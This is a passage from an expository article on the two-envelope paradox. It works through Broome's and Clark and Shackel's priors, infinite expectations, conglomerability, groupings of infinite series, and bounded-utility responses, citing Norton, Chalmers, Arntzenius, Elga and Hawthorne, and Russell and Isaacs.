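Broome's prior becomes an ordinary finite one if you exclude every pair whose smaller amount is more than £2ᵏ. The remaining probabilities add up to slightly less than 1, so you have to rescale them. Clark and Shackel's general calculation shows how this affects the gains.

Before rescaling, the gain at £2ⁿ, multiplied by the probability of holding that amount, is

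½ × 2ⁿ × q(2ⁿ) − ½ × 2ⁿ⁻¹ × q(2ⁿ⁻¹)

The second part of the gain at each amount cancels the first part of the gain at the amount below. The gains from £1 to £2ᵏ therefore add up to the first part of the gain at £2ᵏ, which is ½ × 2ᵏ × q(2ᵏ). For Broome's prior, this is (1/6)(4/3)ᵏ.

The remaining amount you might hold after the cut is the highest, £2ᵏ⁺¹. You hold it if the pair is £2ᵏ and £2ᵏ⁺¹ and you picked the larger envelope, and you are then certain to lose £2ᵏ by swapping. The probability of this is ½ × q(2ᵏ), so the weighted loss is also (1/6)(4/3)ᵏ, which exactly cancels the total gains. Rescaling multiplies the gains and the loss by the same number, so they still cancel. The loss and gains also cancelled in the example with four pairs, where the loss at £16 offset the gains from £1 to £8.

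After rescaling, the figures for four different limits are:

| Highest amount you could hold | Chance of holding it | Loss if you then swap | Average gain per game from all lower amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| £32 | 1 in 26 | £16 | £0.61 |
| £2,048 | 1 in 342 | £1,024 | £2.99 |
| About £2.1 million | 1 in 20,000 | About £1.05 million | £52.57 |
| About £2.2 trillion | 1 in 66 million | About £1.1 trillion | About £16,573 |

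Jackson, Menzies and Oppy's diagnosis is correct in every row, since there is always an amount at which you should not swap. But you become less likely to encounter that amount with each row. Gill imagines cutting off a paradoxical prior so far out that even a million draws would hardly ever reach the cut. The last row is similar, since in a million games you would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of ever holding the top amount. Whenever you held a smaller amount, the expected value of B would favour swapping.

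Each time the limit doubles, you are about two-thirds as likely to hold the top amount but would lose twice as much by swapping it, so the loss weighted by its probability rises by about a third. This weighted loss always equals the total weighted gain from swapping the lower amounts. If there is no limit, there is no top amount, so swapping has a positive expected gain at every amount you could hold.

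## If every amount favours swapping, why not swap?

With a paradoxical prior such as Broome's, you know before you open your envelope that you will want the other one, whatever amount you find. But because you picked at random, A and B are equally likely to contain any given sum, so neither can be better to hold unopened.

The advice to swap at each amount is consistent with this symmetry. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, imagines that one of two players opens his envelope and announces that it holds $16. The other player's envelope must hold $8 or $32, so both players can work out that a swap would favour him. If each player looks in private instead, and he sees $16 while she sees $32, both expect to gain by swapping. He thinks her envelope holds $8 or $32, and she thinks his holds $16 or $64. People with different evidence can reasonably have different expectations,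 so the puzzle is what to do when neither player has looked.

### From each amount to all of them

The separate verdicts give you a reason to swap unopened envelopes only if you add a further principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Oppy co-wrote, calls it expectation conglomerability: if one option has the higher expectation given each possible outcome, it has the higher expectation overall. The principle is correct when the expectations are finite, because the overall expectation is a weighted average of the conditional ones, and raising every number in a list raises its average.

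With a paradoxical prior, E[A] and E[B] are both infinite. Each is a sum of infinitely many finite amounts, so the entry assigns both the same value, +∞, and E[B] is no greater than E[A]. The second claim of the switching argument is true, but the third is false. As Ackermans notes, Arntzenius and McCarthy had already given this diagnosis in *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations* (1997). It has become the usual answer.

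Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, supports this diagnosis with a game in which the two amounts are independent. For each envelope, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and puts in 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. The expectation is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 and so on, which is infinite because every term is 1. Whatever finite sum you find in your envelope, the other still has an infinite expectation, so you would want to swap. Before you look, though, the envelopes are equally good. Any amount you could find falls short of the expectation and makes you want another try, but that is no reason to think beforehand that a second try would be better than the first. Since neither amount is double or half the other by design, the mistake can't be about doubling and halving. It must be the step from "swapping is better given each amount you might find" to "swapping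 is better before you look".

Speaks (2002), in *The two-envelope paradox and inference from an unknown*, argues that even if you know that one of several propositions is true, and that learning which one would make a certain action rational whichever it was, that action may not be rational now.

### Clark and Shackel's finite average

Clark and Shackel think that pointing to the envelopes' infinite value doesn't solve the paradox. Suppose you get nothing for keeping your envelope, while swapping pays you B − A, so you lose money if B is less than A. The envelopes' infinite value is now irrelevant, but the argument for swapping is as tempting as before.

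They also give a prior for which the average of the conditional gains is a modest finite number. The smaller amount is £1 with probability 1/6. Each later probability is half the one before plus an extra 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, so £2 has probability 1/3, £4 has 11/48 and £8 has 25/192. Because of this extra, each pair of amounts is more than half as probable as the one below it, which is enough to make the expected gain from swapping positive at every amount.

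| Your amount | Probability | Chance that B is double | Average gain from swapping | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1/12 | 1 | £1 | 1/12 |
| £2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | £1 | 1/4 |
| £4 | 9/32 | 11/27 | £0.44 | 1/8 |
| £8 | 23/128 | 25/69 | £0.35 | 1/16 |

From £2 onwards, each entry in the last column is half the one before, and the column adds up to 7/12 of a pound, or about 58p. With Broome's prior the total grows without limit, so a sceptic about infinite sums could refuse to draw any conclusion from it. That objection does not apply here because the total is finite.

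The trouble is that the same gains and losses also add up to other totals. The pair £1 and £2 contributes a gain of 1/12 if you hold the £1 and a loss of 1/12 if you hold the £2. The next pair contributes plus and minus 1/3, the next plus and minus 11/24, and so on. What you get depends on which items you add together first:

| Items grouped by | Running totals | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in your envelope | 1/12, 1/3, 11/24, 25/48, … | 7/12 |
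| Total in both envelopes | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Amount in the other envelope | −1/12, −1/3, −11/24, −25/48, … | −7/12 |

This can happen because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity. When the expectation is finite, all three groupings give zero.

Clark and Shackel's solution depends on the definition of an infinite sum as the limit of its running totals. If you group the terms by the amount in your envelope and stop after £8, you have counted the gain from holding £8 when the other envelope has £16, but not the equally likely loss from holding £16 when the other has £8. All the other gains and losses cancel, so the running total of 25/48 comes entirely from that unmatched gain. Grouping by the amount in the other envelope leaves an unmatched loss. Only grouping by the total in both envelopes keeps each gain with its matching loss, so Clark and Shackel conclude that the correct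 expected gain is zero and that you have no reason to swap.

Norton had argued that in such cases there is no correct total. He compares the series to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to add up to 0 or 1 depending on where you put the brackets. Ackermans agrees that E[B − A] is undefined for every paradoxical prior. He also proves that if it were defined it would have to be zero, since exchanging the labels A and B would turn an expected gain of c into one of −c. On his account, 7/12 is well defined, but it is the average, over all the amounts you might find, of the gain you would expect once you had found it, rather than the expected gain from swapping.

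### What looking can and can't gain you

You can see the difference by working out what a definite policy would earn. Suppose you look in your envelope, swap if you find £8 or less, and keep anything larger. With any pair up to £4 and £8, you always swap, which gains nothing on average. With any pair from £16 and £32 upwards, you never swap. Only the pair £8 and £16 matters, because you swap the £8 but keep the £16, so you always finish with the larger sum. Under Clark and Shackel's prior, this gains you £8 in 25 games out of 384, or 25/48 of a pound per game.

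As you raise the limit, the average gain increases towards 7/12, but it comes from a larger and rarer pair each time. If you remove the limit and swap whatever you find, there is no such pair, and you end up with B, which has the same distribution as A. So any limit gives you an advantage, and a higher limit always gives a slightly larger one, but having no limit gives you none.

This bears on a dispute about what to do after you have looked in your envelope. Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, report that Clark and Shackel recommend indifference even then, unless you find £1. Meacham and Weisberg reply that, by ordinary decision theory, you should swap. If you find £4, only two outcomes are possible, so there is no infinite sum, and their average is about 44p more than you have.

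Clark and Shackel had argued from repeated play. In their example, two players each look, and each pays a quarter of the expected gain for the right to take the other's sum. They can't both profit, and over many rounds both will probably lose. This is a sound objection to always swapping, but not to swapping when you find £4, and it overlooks policies of swapping only up to a limit. In a later reply, Clark and Shackel add that, under these priors, swapping has an expected gain at every amount above £1 if it has one at any. They conclude that the expected gain at each of those amounts must be zero, because the proper average is zero. But that inference assumes that gains at every amount would make the average positive, which is the principle in question. Meacham and Weisberg have the stronger case, since you can consistently swap after looking and see no point in swapping before.

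They also deny that Clark and Shackel have shown why zero is correct for unopened envelopes. Everyone accepts that each gain has an equally likely loss. The dispute is about whether the two must enter the running total together, so a person who preferred another grouping would not be persuaded. And if the symmetry of the game is enough to make the envelopes equally good, no sum is needed. Clark and Shackel answer that nobody defends the other groupings for this game, because the labels A and B are arbitrary. In their view, we need to explain how to choose a grouping when the choice matters.

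Meacham and Weisberg require an expectation's series to converge absolutely, meaning that its total would still be finite if every loss counted as a gain. Clark and Shackel also object to this requirement, because they think ordinary convergence is enough. But a gamble's possible outcomes have no natural order, and only absolute convergence guarantees the same total in every order. Ackermans notes that the textbook definition of an expected value covers only series that converge absolutely.

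### Does it matter which envelope came first?

Clark and Shackel support their approach mainly with a game in which they think you should swap. Someone first puts an amount in envelope A, chosen with the probabilities in the table above. If A holds £1, they put £2 in B. Otherwise they put double or half of A's amount in B, with the chances the table gives for that amount. You receive A and may swap it for B. Clark and Shackel say that swapping is always rational and gains 7/12 on average. They conclude that the right calculation follows the causal structure, that is, how the sums came to be in the envelopes. They compare this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled two boxes according to a forecast of your choice, so your choice is evidence about the contents but can't change them.

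But this game has exactly the same probabilities as the symmetric one. For example, the chance that A holds £4 and B holds £8 is 9/32 × 11/27 = 11/96, and the chance that A holds £8 and B holds £4 is 23/128 × 44/69, which is also 11/96. The same is true of every other pair, so you could not tell from any record of results, however long, which game people had been playing. In Ali's game, by contrast, a fair coin decides between double and half at every amount, so the second envelope does tend to hold more. In this game the filler's chances vary with the amount in A in exactly the way needed to restore the symmetry. If you should swap in this game but be indifferent in the symmetric one, the only possible reason is the order in which the envelopes were filled, and that order does not affect your chances of any prize.

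In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) show how this reasoning can lose a gambler money. The gambler owns ticket A, which will be worth $1, $2, $4 or some higher power of two, and has an infinite expectation. For one cent, lottery officials offer to replace it with ticket B. Once they know A's value, they will roll a seven-sided die and make B worth double with probability 3/7 or half with probability 4/7, except that B is worth $2 if A is worth $1. The gambler accepts because the exchange has a positive expected gain at every possible value of A. For another cent, the officials then offer a third ticket, related to B exactly as B was related to A. The gambler accepts again and receives ticket A, having paid two cents in total.

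A rule based on causal order would stop the gambler after the first exchange, since A's value is set first. But he would still pay for a ticket with the same chances of the same prizes as the one he gave up. It seems more reasonable to treat A and B as equally good in both games, which requires only the rule that two options are equally good if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

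### Other principles in doubt

Ackermans shows that you can rebuild the argument for swapping on rules that don't mention E[B] or E[A]. One is preference reflection, which he takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. It says that the value you now give an option should match your expectation of the value you will give it later. If you are going to look in envelope A, you expect to value a swap at 7/12 under Clark and Shackel's prior, so you should value it at 7/12 now. Since the expected gain from swapping is undefined, you have to give up either this rule or the prior. You can keep the better-known reflection principle, which says that you should adopt the probabilities of a better-informed future self if you know them, because you don't yet know which amount you will find and so don't know what those probabilities will be.

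Under another rule, proposed by the philosopher Alan Hájek, you should not choose an option if you are certain that a rational future self will wish you had chosen the other one, unless both options have this drawback. If you will look in A whatever you decide, you are certain to regret keeping it, so the rule tells you to swap. Ackermans counts this against the rule, which many philosophers reject on other grounds. But if you will open only the envelope you end up with, you will regret either choice, so Hájek's exception applies.

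The two-envelope case is not a counterexample to ordinary dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that pays more in every possible state of the world. Swapping doesn't meet that condition, because it loses you money whenever you hold the larger sum.

### What does each way out cost?

You could ban priors with infinite expectations. Ackermans thinks such priors are probably irrational in realistic situations, but he describes a case where one seems right. Someone fills the envelopes by tossing a biased coin, which works just like the die rolls behind Broome's prior. If you know this, and know that there is no limit on the money, your probabilities should match the coin's, but a ban would forbid that. Gill doubts that a ban would help much. Even if a distant cut-off makes every expectation finite, he thinks expectations are still no guide to what you should do.

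A different proposal limits utility rather than money. Suppose that money beyond £1 million is worth nothing to you. If you find £1,048,576, doubling it gains you nothing and halving it makes you much worse off, so you should keep it. In general, if your utility has an upper and a lower limit, both envelopes have the same finite expected utility, so swapping can't raise your expected utility at every amount. The limit on your utility replaces the limit on the world's money in Jackson, Menzies and Oppy's version.

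Every amount can favour swapping even if each extra pound matters less to you than the one before. If every doubling of a sum adds one unit of utility, Broome's game gives you no reason to swap amounts above £1, because half is more likely than double. But the organiser can instead fill the envelopes with neighbouring sums from the list £2, £4, £16, £256, £65,536 and so on, where each sum is the square of the last. These are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units to you, so with Broome's probabilities every amount favours swapping again. Similar lists exist for any utility that rises smoothly without an upper limit.

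Powers (2015), in *Paradox-Proof Utility Functions for Heavy-Tailed Payoffs*, works out which utility functions block the paradox when the prior is fixed. In the ordinary game, the function only has to remove the reason to swap over some range of amounts. Powers constructs one that bends sharply at small sums and is linear above them. Expected utility is still infinite, but a player who finds between 1 and 1.5 units of money has no reason to swap. Chalmers's independent envelopes require more, because expected utility must be finite. As the prizes become more extreme, utility has to level off more and more, until only a function with a fixed upper limit blocks the paradox.

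Limiting utility in this way has odd consequences. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine Methuselah claiming that he would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function fits them. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that "timid" views, which include bounded utility, tend to require implausibly extreme caution. These views can also make the best choice depend on what happened in remote parts of the universe that you can't affect.

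If you keep unbounded utility, you have to give up conglomerability, and Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that this is a more serious drawback than it seems. Their character Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a gamble with the same prizes as one of Chalmers's envelopes. A stranger offers to exchange it for another such ticket plus $100, and she pays $50 for the ride to get there. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the exchange and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

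Sealed envelopes with Broome's prior create the same trap on a smaller scale. Suppose you can exchange A for B plus 10p, the trip costs 5p, and you learn what B holds when you arrive. Whatever the amount, A is worth at least 20p more than B on average, so you keep A and have wasted 5p. Giving up conglomerability protects you from the gambler's two exchanges, because you no longer have to accept the first, but it does not protect you here.

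Planning ahead doesn't fully help. In another version of the story, Lin foresees that information will change her mind and pays $50 to avoid receiving it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne maintain that people who lose money in such ways are not necessarily irrational, but are unable to bind themselves to a plan. Russell and Isaacs object that this defence has nothing to do with infinity, so it would equally excuse someone who broke the finite version of the rule. The statistician Leonard Savage called that version the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer one option whichever of finitely many things turned out to be true, you should prefer it now. A common argument for Savage's principle is that people who violate it can end up doing what Lin does, which is to foresee regret, pay to avoid information and choose plans that are certain to do worse than others.

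Russell and Isaacs show that bounded utility is enough to avoid these troubles but not strictly necessary. You may even regard one good as infinitely better than another, as long as there is no endless series of prospects each at least twice as good as the one before. Anyone who values money linearly fails this condition in the two-envelope game, because £1, £2, £4 and so on form such a series. Methuselah's preferences, which Russell and Isaacs also find reasonable, fail it too. They admit that they don't know which side of this conflict to give up.
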